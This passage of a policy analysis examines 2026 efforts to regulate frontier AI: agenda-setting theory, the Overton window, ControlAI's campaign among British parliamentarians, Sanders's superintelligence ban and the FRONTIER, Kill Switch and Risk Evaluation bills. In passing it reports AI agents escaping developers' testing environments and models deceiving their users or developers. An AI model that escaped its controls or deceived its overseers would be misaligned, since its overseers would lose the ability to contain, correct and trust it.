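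To separate the effect of the warnings from that of the attack, a researcher would need a legislature that had heard about only one of them. Other countries' parliaments could offer a rough comparison, but their members followed the same news. Interviews with congressional staff about what they read and when would help more.

It is also too early to say that the attack failed as a focusing event. If Congress took as long as it did after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, a law prompted by the Hugging Face attack would reach the president in December 2027. Several AI bills already exist, which helps the chances of legislation, but the attack left less visible damage than an oil spill does.

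### Whether Kingdon's theory explains windows only afterwards

Critics object that Kingdon's theory can fit any outcome. Congress did not pass a kill-switch law in September, which an analyst can explain by saying that the three streams never met, but if it had, the same analyst could have said that Coxon joined them. Lehane and Semafor's reporters used the word "window" a week apart and reached opposite conclusions, and the theory gave no simple way to tell at the time which was right.

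Supporters of the theory share part of this worry. Cairney (2018) argues in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs* that the flexible metaphor of streams and windows is the theory's weakness, though many scholars regard it as the theory's strength. He writes that most scholars describe the theory superficially, do not explain what the metaphor means and struggle to apply it systematically.

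One reply is that the theory does rule something out, because it implies that Congress will rarely pass a major law in response to alarm unless there is also a developed proposal and willing politicians. The events of September 2026 are consistent with this, although counting votes would have led to the same prediction. If Congress had passed a law within days of Coxon's posts, over the objections of the president and the Speaker, that would have been strong evidence against Kingdon's theory.

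Researchers can also measure the streams before they know the outcome. *Classifying Problem and Solution Framing in Congressional Social Media* separates posts by members of Congress about problems from posts about solutions. A surge in posts about problems, without a similar surge in posts about solutions, would show that a problem had reached Congress before a proposal was ready. The method captures the political stream less well, and members post for many reasons, but a count made before the outcome can't be adjusted later to fit it. Cairney (2024), in *Kingdon's multiple streams framework*, expects stricter methods to appeal to a small core of specialists, but not to the many scholars who have read only Kingdon.

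The next Congress offers a better chance to test Kingdon's theory. Before 3 January 2027, an analyst could write down three conditions: that hearings on dangerous AI continue at least at the rate of autumn 2026, that the senior Democrat and the senior Republican on the main committee support the same published bill, and that Trump has not threatened to veto it. The theory would predict that a law is much more likely in months when all three hold than in months when only one does. The conditions must not come too close to describing passage, because anyone could predict a law from "60 senators support the bill and the president will sign it" without the theory. One Congress is only one case, so a fair test would apply the same conditions to other technologies and years.

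## Whether bold proposals widen the range of acceptable policy

Kingdon thought that a proposal usually survives only if it fits the values of the people who would have to vote for it. A ban on superintelligence probably fails that test in Congress today, but its supporters hope that proposing it will widen the Overton window, the range of policies a politician can support at a given time without serious political damage.

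### What Overton claimed

Joseph Overton was an executive at the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. In the 1990s he wanted to explain to donors why they should fund arguments for policies that no politician would support. For a given issue, such as schooling, he ranked the possible policies by how much government they involved. At any given time only part of the ranking was politically safe, and a politician who championed anything outside it risked losing the next election. Overton died in 2003, and his colleague Joseph Lehman later named the idea the Overton window.

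The Center claims that politicians mostly find out where the window is and stay inside it. The window moves when the public changes its mind, so Overton thought a think tank should try to change public opinion. The Center accepts that a politician can move the window by endorsing an unpopular policy, but considers this rare.

Many people now use "Overton window" for the idea that an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable, but Overton's argument didn't depend on this. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* concludes that Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. If he is right, then on Overton's account his bill responded to a shift in the window rather than causing it.

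The Overton window also differs from the agenda, which concerns what gets attention, and from feasibility, which concerns what can pass. The proposed ban on superintelligence received plenty of attention in September 2026, although few members of Congress had backed it. Hardly anyone would lose an election over more money for government AI testing, but Congress may never get round to providing it. A bill can be both acceptable and prominent and still fail, because 41 senators or a veto can stop it.

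The theory has some weaknesses. Nobody has a standard way to find the window's edges, so people may be tempted to locate them afterwards and say that a policy was inside the window because the politician who backed it survived. The window also differs between politicians, since Sanders might safely hold a position in Vermont that would lose a Republican in rural Texas his seat. And politicians can misjudge the public. David Broockman and Christopher Skovron surveyed American state legislative candidates in 2012 and 2014 and found that candidates in both parties overestimated how conservative their constituents were.

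In *Follow the Leader?* (2012), the political scientist Gabriel Lenz found that many voters first decide which politician they like and then adopt that politician's policies. This challenges the idea that politicians mainly follow voters, and it would make it easier for a popular leader to move the Overton window than the Mackinac Center suggests.

AI policies are also hard to rank on a single scale. Most people would call a ban on superintelligence more extreme than compulsory audits. But if superintelligence is decades away, a simple ban on it would cost companies almost nothing next year, while audits would cost them money immediately.

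### How to tell whether the window has moved

Several kinds of evidence could show a shift, though each can mislead.

| Evidence | What it can show | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories of a statement | Legislators willing to associate themselves with an idea | A vague statement commits them to little |
| Sponsors of a bill | Legislators willing to back a specific text | Members with safe seats risk little |
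| Recorded votes | Where every member stands | Party leaders can prevent a vote |
| Later election results | Whether a position cost a politician support | Voters also care about many other things |

Election results come closest to measuring the range of acceptable policy as Overton defined it, but they are the hardest evidence to interpret. Alex Bores's defeat in Manhattan and William Lawrence's win in Michigan don't show how much their positions on AI helped or hurt them. To find out, a researcher would need to compare many similar candidates who took different positions. In the meantime, ten new sponsors from competitive districts would be better evidence than thirty from safe ones, because legislators in competitive districts have more to lose.

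### Agreement that people hide

The economist Timur Kuran's *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995) describes one way opinion can seem to change very quickly. Social pressure can lead people to misrepresent their views, which Kuran called "preference falsification". If many people do this, each of them may think they are almost alone in what they really think.

In a 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, Kuran used an example to show how a small change in one person's willingness to protest can bring in many others. He imagined ten people who will each protest only once a certain share of the ten are protesting. Their thresholds are 0%, 20%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 100%. The first person protests alone, because 10% is too small a share for anyone else to join. If the second person's threshold falls from 20% to 10%, that person joins and brings the share to 20%, which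 is enough for the third, and this continues until nine of the ten are protesting.

Legislators who privately worry about superintelligence could be in the same position. A public list of colleagues who share the worry would make it safer to speak up, and each new name would make it safer still. If this is what happens, those who join must have held the view before the campaign reached them, and legislators should join at a faster rate as the list grows.

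Faster growth alone would not prove Kuran right, because we should also see it if colleagues persuade one another. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to ask legislators for their views in confidence before the campaign begins.

### Radical flanks

In the 1980s, the sociologist Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate organisations in the American civil rights movement had risen as more radical ones became prominent. He called a radical group's influence on the moderates in its movement a radical flank effect, which can be positive or negative. The radicals' prominence may have led donors to prefer the moderates, but donors and radicals could also have been responding to the same events.

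Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg tested the effect in two online experiments, published in 2022, with 2,772 participants in total. One was about animal rights and the other about climate change. Participants read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers kept the description of the moderate group the same and varied how radical the other group was. When the other group used radical tactics, such as destroying property, participants saw the moderates as less radical, identified with them more and supported them more.

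But the experiment also tested tactics and goals separately, and radical goals did not produce the effect. Sanders's bill has a radical goal, but introducing a bill is one of the most conventional tactics a senator has. ControlAI's tactics are even milder. García Martínez advises advocates to wear a suit and to accept a coffee when an MP offers one. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that a bold bill helps a moderate one.

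Other research is mixed. Gábor Simonovits found in survey experiments published in 2017 that voters saw a mainstream position as more centrist when a more extreme one appeared beside it. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to spend two hours a week for two years counselling young offenders. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to chaperone one trip to the zoo, and half agreed, compared with 17% of students who were asked only about the zoo trip. In a follow-up experiment the advantage disappeared when a different person made the smaller request. It seems that students agreed because they were returning a concession, and that the contrast between the requests wasn't enough to persuade them.

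If legislators behave like those students, a sponsor who drops a proposed ban and offers an audit bill instead might gain votes, but the ban would not help a rival's audit bill. However, legislators bargain repeatedly, with help from advisers and while voters watch, so a student's response to a stranger may not tell us much about how legislators would respond.

A bold bill can also work as a threat. A company might support a mild law if it thought the alternative was a ban. The threat requires a real chance that the bold bill will pass, but not hidden agreement or contrast.

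### Why bold demands can backfire

Feinberg and Willer have also found evidence of backlash. In six experiments they reported with Chloe Kovacheff in 2020, people supported a movement less when its protesters used more extreme tactics. Together with the 2022 study, this suggests that radicals can harm their own reputation while helping more moderate allies. But the 2020 study was also about tactics, so it is only weak evidence that a bold bill would put voters off.

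Party conflict seems a more serious danger for AI policy. The political scientist Frances Lee found that senators divide more along party lines on issues that the president has made part of his agenda, even when those issues have little to do with ideology. The independent analyst found that the parties are not yet divided over whether to take AGI seriously. If a ban became known as a Congressional Progressive Caucus project that Trump opposed, Republicans who worry about AGI might find it harder to support any safety bill.

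A bold demand can also make its supporters lose credibility if it defines the danger so broadly that it covers ordinary products. They may also refuse a compromise they could have won. García Martínez tells advocates to decide in advance which parts of a policy are essential, so that they don't "lose the permit over a windowsill". This is good advice, but a campaign that has told its supporters that only a ban is enough may struggle to follow it.

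### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI began asking British parliamentarians to sign a statement about superintelligence in late 2024. lgonza and a co-author report that 125 had signed by 5 May 2026. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About 48.5% of the politicians ControlAI met who were not already supporters signed after the meeting.

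The statement is less bold than ControlAI's aims. Its signatories cite the experts' warning about extinction, add that superintelligent AI "would compromise national and global security", and ask the government to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation" on the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so the policy was already well within the range acceptable to Labour MPs, who had just won an election on it. By contrast, Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, says that superintelligence must not be developed at all. The statement does not call for this, so signing it does not show that the 125 signatories support a ban.

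The bold part of ControlAI's statement was the word "extinction". García Martínez writes that when ControlAI first showed the statement to MPs and staff, they all told her that nobody would sign it, but people did. This is the campaign's best evidence about the Overton window, because people whose careers depend on judging political risk had overestimated the risk of signing. It doesn't show whether the window moved or had always been wider than they thought.

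García Martínez's account of the campaign's growth resembles Kuran's theory. The first supporters were the hardest to win because they took the greatest risk. The number of supporters then rose steadily to about 40 or 50, after which they began introducing colleagues and meetings became easier to arrange. The dates and totals she and others give allow a rough check.

| Period | Signatures added | Average per month |
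|---|---|---|
| November 2024 to mid-May 2025 | About 25 | 4 |
| Mid-May to December 2025 | About 75 | 11 |
| December 2025 to 5 May 2026 | About 25 | 5 |

The first row assumes that a third of the 70 or so parliamentarians in her first batch of briefings had signed by the end of that period. Signing sped up in the second half of 2025, as she says, but then the rate fell by about half. In early 2026 she wrote that the message was spreading "faster and faster". That may have been true of debates and questions to ministers, but not of signatures. Signing may have slowed because the most sympathetic parliamentarians had already signed, or because ControlAI spent more of its time on debates and legislation.

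A second calculation suggests that many people signed without being persuaded in a meeting. If 48.5% of about 160 meetings produced a signature, about 78 signatures came from meetings, and almost 50 people signed by email or before their meeting started. Lgonza and the co-author attribute only 5 to 10 signatures to emails from constituents. The rest could have come from people who already agreed and were waiting for others to join them, as Kuran would predict, or from people persuaded by their colleagues.

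Other evidence points to persuasion. Andrea reports that ControlAI often meets legislators who had never heard of the risks and who leave as supporters. These legislators can't have been hiding their support beforehand. Probably some legislators were persuaded and others revealed views they already held, but nobody has measured how many of each there were.

The 48.5% figure is also weak evidence about parliamentarians in general, since it covers only those who accepted a meeting. About 46 MPs signed, which is about 7% of the House of Commons.

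Lgonza and the co-author compared the campaign with eight others and ranked it at or near the top for speed. The comparison has some value, although they belong to a group that some ControlAI staff founded, took much of their data from ControlAI, and let it comment on their draft. Zero Hour, a climate campaign, won the support of 192 MPs and 54 peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI won about 70 a year at Westminster over the 16 months that the post counts. García Martínez says that the briefings began in September 2024, which would lower the rate to 56 a year over 20 months. Both rates are higher than Zero Hour's, and ControlAI's subject was newer and stranger. But the People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, well over twice ControlAI's rate among MPs.

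When a bold proposal succeeds quickly, that doesn't necessarily mean it changed what politicians would accept. Friends of the Earth's "Big Ask" campaign wanted a law that would bind the government to cut carbon emissions, which no country had passed before. It won the signatures of 412 MPs, 64% of the House, and the government announced a climate bill 18 months after the campaign began. The demand became law, but Friends of the Earth had more than 100 staff, about 200,000 people wrote to their MPs, and most politicians already accepted that climate change was a problem.

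### What the British campaign has changed

The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026, once about an international moratorium. Lgonza and a co-author write that the debates followed the campaign, while Andrea says ControlAI's work led to them. It is safer to say that the debates followed the campaign, since García Martínez herself gives other reasons for parliamentarians' growing interest.

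On 18 March Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment, NC12, to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. He drafted it with the organisation's help, and eleven other MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru sponsored it. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency reasonably likely to cause severe, large-scale harm to people, serious damage to national security or widespread disruption of critical infrastructure. The minister would also have to report on the possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

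Even if all 12 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement, they would be only about a quarter of the MPs who signed it. Some of the others may not have been asked, but the gap suggests how much less support a specific power can attract than a general statement. By early May the House had not considered the amendment.

Backbenchers can widen the range of views an MP can safely express and still not change the government's programme. The government has not introduced the binding regulation that Labour promised, and ministers have not committed to a bill when answering questions about AGI. ControlAI has briefed the prime minister's office, but lgonza and a co-author found roughly one documented ministerial meeting for it, compared with hundreds for the AI industry.

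ControlAI also worked in the opposite order from a radical flank, so if its campaign has widened the range of acceptable policy, it did so by starting with a mild request. García Martínez says that it moved on to the case for prohibition as parliamentarians learned more. Some followed, and MPs called for a ban on superintelligence in December 2025. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, later quoted a British legislator who told colleagues that the country could not allow anyone to develop superintelligence.

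ControlAI's work in Canada could provide a better test. One employee there met about 100 legislators in nine months, and ControlAI has since begun openly campaigning to prohibit superintelligence. If Canadian legislators sign on to the campaign at a rate close to 48.5%, the milder wording in Britain may have been unnecessary.

### The bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, and Axios called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates the bill's introduction to the same day, but The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September and that Greg Casar introduced the House bill, H.R. 10538, the next day. Yassamin Ansari,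 an Arizona Democrat, was among the original House sponsors.

The sponsors narrowed their definition of superintelligence between the two dates. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sen. Bernie Sanders's office first defined it as AI that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That definition would have banned AGI as well. On the day of the announcement, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which the company's president, Greg Brockman, said might qualify as AGI. If he was right, the ban as first described could have covered a product OpenAI was already selling.

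By 23 September, the definition in the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, required AI to exceed human performance across most domains. This is closer to the term's usual meaning, though it would still include a system only slightly better than people. Both versions also cover AI able to disempower humanity, however it performs on other tasks.

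The bill would do much more than ban superintelligence:

- It would pause the development of advanced AI, which the House bill generally defines as any system trained with at least 10^25 calculations. That is a tenth of the threshold in New York's RAISE Act. A new secretary of AI would adjust the figure every year.
- During the pause, developers could not train, modify or fine-tune these systems, or deploy any that they had not yet released.
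- The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written safety rules. After that, companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release.
- It would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.
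- People who recklessly broke certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could face a ten-year ban from the industry. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* says that the prison terms would apply to certain company decision-makers and to individuals outside companies.
- Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

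Parts of the bill would apply to existing AI. AI systems sometimes deceive their users or developers, so a regulator who read the precursor rule broadly could ban many current models. The restriction on modifying a model might also prevent a developer from fixing a dangerous fault during the pause, unless the bill makes an exception. The length of the pause would depend heavily on the president. A president who disliked the pause could fill the department's posts quickly and have it approve weak rules, while one who liked it could leave posts empty.

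A legislator who thinks superintelligence is fifty years away could support the permanent ban as a precaution, though the immediate pause would be harder to justify.

### How people received it

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), an AP report in the Los Angeles Times, described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind who said he was speaking for himself. Their support helps answer the charge that only people who don't understand AI want to stop it.

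Trump had told the United Nations a day earlier that his administration would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", as Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports. He also said official documents would now use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". If people adopt this usage, some voters may think a ban on superintelligence is a ban on all AI, and polls on the subject will become even harder to interpret.

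Opponents also argued that a pause would let China catch up. Global News reports that Sanders thinks the United States would have to cooperate with China, as it did with the Soviet Union on nuclear arms control. The bill would make international agreements an aim of American policy, but it would not delay the domestic pause until China had signed one.

Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously but that "a more measured approach is necessary". His response fits the idea of a radical flank effect, because the bill gave him a chance to present his group as the reasonable alternative. But there is no sign that the bill changed his position, since he had called for an enforceable deal between Trump and Xi the day before Sanders announced the ban.

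### Whether a milder bill gained support

The radical flank theory is right about this bill only if some legislators accepted a moderate proposal because the ban existed. The order of events gives little reason to think they did. Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, almost three months before Sanders's announcement. *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, from Rep. Trahan's office, had also outlined a narrower law on independent verification and serious safety incidents before the ban appeared.

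Another mild bill came out on the same day as the ban. Common Dreams reports that Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which would direct a federal agency to publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents. They must have written most of it before they could see the reaction to Sanders.

Later in September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up work on AI bills. According to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they pointed to AI agents that had escaped from controlled environments. The Los Angeles Times reports that possible 2028 presidential candidates were rushing to publish AI plans, and that Maryland's governor, Wes Moore, released his a day before Sanders introduced the bill. These politicians may have found it easier to speak because Sanders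 had already gone further, but Jacob Coxon's resignation, Dario Amodei's essay and the coming election are at least as good an explanation.

The ban has not clearly hurt the moderate bills either. Democrats and Republicans formed an AI safety caucus in November, which would have been less likely if Sanders had made the whole subject partisan. We can't know whether the caucus might have been larger without his bill.

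The midterms may make the ban more useful as a threat. Its sponsors wanted Democrats to treat it as a top priority if they won Congress, and Ansari has called for a pause and a ban to lead the party's agenda "on day 1". Companies have more reason to worry about the bill when a sympathetic party controls the House floor, though Trump could still veto it. The current bills will lapse on 3 January 2027, so how many members sponsor a new version, and which districts they represent, will be an early sign of whether the idea has gained support.

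The British case does not show a radical flank effect either. The order of events fits the theory, since MPs were calling for a prohibition by December 2025 and NC12, a milder measure, came three months later. But NC12's lead sponsor already supported ControlAI, which helped to draft it. The evidence would be better if an MP had rejected emergency powers, heard the case for a ban and then accepted the powers as a compromise.

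Researchers could look for such cases in Congress, which records the date each cosponsor joins a bill. They could compare how quickly the FRONTIER Act gained cosponsors before and after 3 September, and do the same for technology bills unrelated to superintelligence. But Coxon resigned only five days after the announcement, so even a sharp increase would be hard to attribute to Sanders.

An experiment would be more convincing, and Schiff and Schiff's study of state legislators' offices offers a model. A researcher could send every office a summary of the same incident-reporting bill and tell a random half of them that some legislators want to ban superintelligence. Higher support for the reporting bill in that half would be good evidence that a bold proposal helps a moderate one, and lower support would be evidence of backlash.

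## Which proposals have become law in the United States

By 4 December 2026, Congress had passed no law that limits how companies build or release frontier models. California, New York and Illinois had each passed a law that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The main federal provision on AGI, a short part of a defence act, created a committee to study AGI.

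The table starts with the measures that depend least on AGI arriving soon.

| Measure | Main content | Dependence on AGI arriving soon | Status on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | None | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Safety plans, incident reports, a state oversight office | None | Signed, starts on 1 January 2027 |
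| Illinois's SB 315 | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits | None | Signed, starts on 1 January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act | Similar federal duties, and a power to suspend models | None | In a House committee, with a revision under way |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Means of shutting AI down, and a federal power to order it | Little | Introduced in the House, no floor vote |
| MONITOR Act | Apparently independent monitors inside AI companies | Little | Proposed in the Senate, no vote |
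| SAFE AI Act | House proposal on AI safety | Unclear | Outline only |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Compulsory federal testing, and plans for superintelligence | Some | Introduced in the Senate, no floor vote |
| Defence act provision | Pentagon committee on future AI, including AGI | Considerable, because the committee expires in 2027 | Law since December 2025 |
| AGI Safety Act | Legal duties for AGI itself | Complete, since it does nothing without AGI | Apparently never introduced |

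### What the enacted laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill by the same author, Scott Wiener. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious incidents to the state, and they may not punish employees who raise concerns.

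The New York and Illinois laws follow the same design. All three mainly require developers to disclose what they are doing, and none appears to let officials reject a model before its release. New York's legislature originally voted to forbid the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments demanded by Governor Hochul removed that ban. A legislator could support any of these laws without expecting AGI, because today's models can already help people attack computer systems.

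The defence act that President Trump signed in December 2025 mentions AGI by name. It required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. Senior Pentagon officials on the committee must study where AI is heading (including towards AGI), how far rival countries have got, and how the military should adopt and control such systems. Their report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027, and the committee expires at the end of 2027.

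The provision places no requirements on AI companies and carried little political risk for its supporters. It was one small part of an enormous annual bill, so few members are likely to have voted for the bill because of it. The act therefore shows that planning for AGI is acceptable to Congress, but it is poor evidence that members expect AGI soon.

### What the FRONTIER Act would do

Members introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026, though Crowell & Moring give the date as June. Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reported the introduction on 23 July. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) gives the same date and the number H.R. 9925, and the text of the bill is stamped 22 July. The June date probably comes from confusion with the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Jay Obernolte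 and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan published on 4 June and later drew on for the FRONTIER Act.

The bill came days after the public learned of the Hugging Face attack and six weeks before Bernie Sanders announced his ban on superintelligence. In a release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, one sponsor, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said an advanced AI had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". The sponsors had written most of the bill before the attack, as we would expect from Kingdon's theory.

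U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers of developer. Each tier has all the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations | Publish a report on each new model, and report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for a yearly audit |
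| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Undergo continuous assessment by a licensed private verifier |

A developer counts as large only if it meets both the revenue and the spending test. This leaves a gap that matters if AGI is near, because a laboratory that planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence could spend $5 billion and still have no duty to write a safety plan. It would have to report incidents, and the government could order it to stop, but officials might know little about it beforehand.

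The bill also lets the regulator raise the computing threshold but not lower it, so more efficient training could put capable models outside the law, as it could under the RAISE Act. The leading companies will probably stay above the threshold because they keep using more computing power, but smaller developers that catch up with them may be below it.

Verifiers would judge whether a very large developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under a literal reading, a model with enormous expected medical benefits could pass despite a substantial chance of killing thousands of people. Verifiers would also have to estimate the value of future benefits, mostly from the developer's figures.

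Andrew Freedman, whose organisation Fathom promotes this approach, argues in a statement collected by Capitol Releases that a competitive market of verifiers can keep up with AI better than fixed rules. Competition could also reward lenient verifiers, because developers choose whom to hire. The bill is meant to prevent this by requiring verifiers to be independent of the industry. It also requires the government to revoke a verifier's licence if models it approved turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the verifier had warned the developer and recommended a fix.

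The commerce secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, though the secretary could renew a final order by making a new finding. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

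Under the bill, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, because the bill, unlike the final RAISE Act, counts a loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident even if nobody is hurt. To suspend the model, the secretary would have had to show a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage. The attack did no harm on that scale, but that would not have ruled out a suspension, because the test is about what the model might do next.

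Critics of the July bill have focused on what its sponsors left out of the June draft. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the draft offered an existing Commerce Department office $100 million a year for three years and special powers to hire experts. The July bill gives nearly all the work to a new under secretary but includes no such funding. This is a serious weakness, because the European experts in Ojanen and colleagues' study rated resources for enforcement highly. Another post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, notes that the July bill also dropped the draft's protection for whistleblowers. Employees could still tell the government about a danger, but the bill would not stop their employer from firing them for it.

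On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and said the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Lau and colleagues report that the updated version would widen incident reporting and make developers disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

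### How the main frontier bills differ

Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would have the Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, test models above a computing threshold before developers could market them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Within 360 days of enactment, the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress.

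According to the text on congress.wiki, the bill also directs the programme to develop options, including "potential nationalization", for preventing or managing superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". This condition resembles a trigger clause without a measurable threshold, so senators who think superintelligence is far off could accept it. A conservative senator might still object to a Republican's bill that mentions nationalising companies.

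The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, is narrower. It was introduced on 23 July, the same day as the FRONTIER Act, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*

| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act, July version | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Department of Energy | New under secretary in the Commerce Department | Department of Homeland Security |
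| Testing | Compulsory government testing | Private verifiers for the largest developers | No testing programme among its main provisions |
| Licensing | No formal licence, but developers must take part before release | Licences for verifiers, none for models | None |
| Power to block a model | Developers who refuse to take part may not release their models | Commerce secretary can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Homeland security secretary can order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |

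The Risk Evaluation Act would have the government step in before a model is released, the FRONTIER Act once a disaster looked imminent, and the Kill Switch Act after one had begun. The earlier the government steps in, the more often it will delay models that are safe. But if the first serious accident could not be reversed, a shutdown order might come too late. A kill switch would also not work on copies that the developer had let other people download.

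The Risk Evaluation Act would make developers take part in the programme of testing before release, but it does not appear to set a standard their models must pass. If the testers found a dangerous ability, they might not be able to do much about it until Congress passed another law. The bill also would not protect people from a model that escaped during development, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

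Two draft bills that no member of Congress has introduced differ on who should decide whether to halt a model. Under the draft that Anthropic gave Congress, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. Under the other, the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could act first and defend the decision later. Anthropic's approach gives companies more protection from a president who wants to punish them, but the FRONTIER Act's is faster, which matters if a model is already copying itself onto other computers.

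The other draft, from John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz, would impose a "duty of care", a general obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm, according to *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), a Reuters report reposted by Ya Libnan. The commerce secretary could demand proof of those precautions and send in government auditors. Such a duty can still apply as the technology changes, but developers would not know what counts as reasonable until regulators or courts told them.

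Several other proposals are less developed. The California senator Adam Schiff wrote in a September post, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), that the country was hurtling "towards AGI and the unknown". He called for a law to put independent monitors inside AI companies, and his MONITOR Act apparently takes up the idea. The House members Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of their SAFE AI Act in November. It is separate from Senator Mark Warner's proposal of the same name, under which the national standards institute would lead a process for testing models.

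Raja Krishnamoorthi said in June 2025 that his AGI Safety Act would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to comply with the laws that apply to people. He does not seem to have introduced it.

### Whether bills that don't need AGI win more support

Most of these measures would still make sense if AGI were decades away. Incident reports, audits and whistleblower protections are useful for any AI that can attack a computer network. Government testing is too, although the Risk Evaluation Act's plans for superintelligence could wait. The Pentagon's committee would lose much of its value because it would disband long before AGI arrived. The AGI Safety Act would cost almost nothing until then, but Congress would have time to write a better one.

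From a quick look at the record, measures that don't depend on AGI seem to attract more votes. On 16 September the House voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act, which concerns the electricity costs of data centres. Congress has never held a comparable vote on superintelligence.

But the Ratepayer Protection Act is also a mild bill. It would direct state regulators only to consider making large data centres pay for the grid upgrades they need, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026). The provision on the Pentagon's committee, which became law, is openly about AGI, and it is mild too. The FRONTIER Act would impose real costs without depending on AGI, yet by mid-November it had only 11 cosponsors, up from five in July. Together with Obernolte, they make up under 3% of the House.

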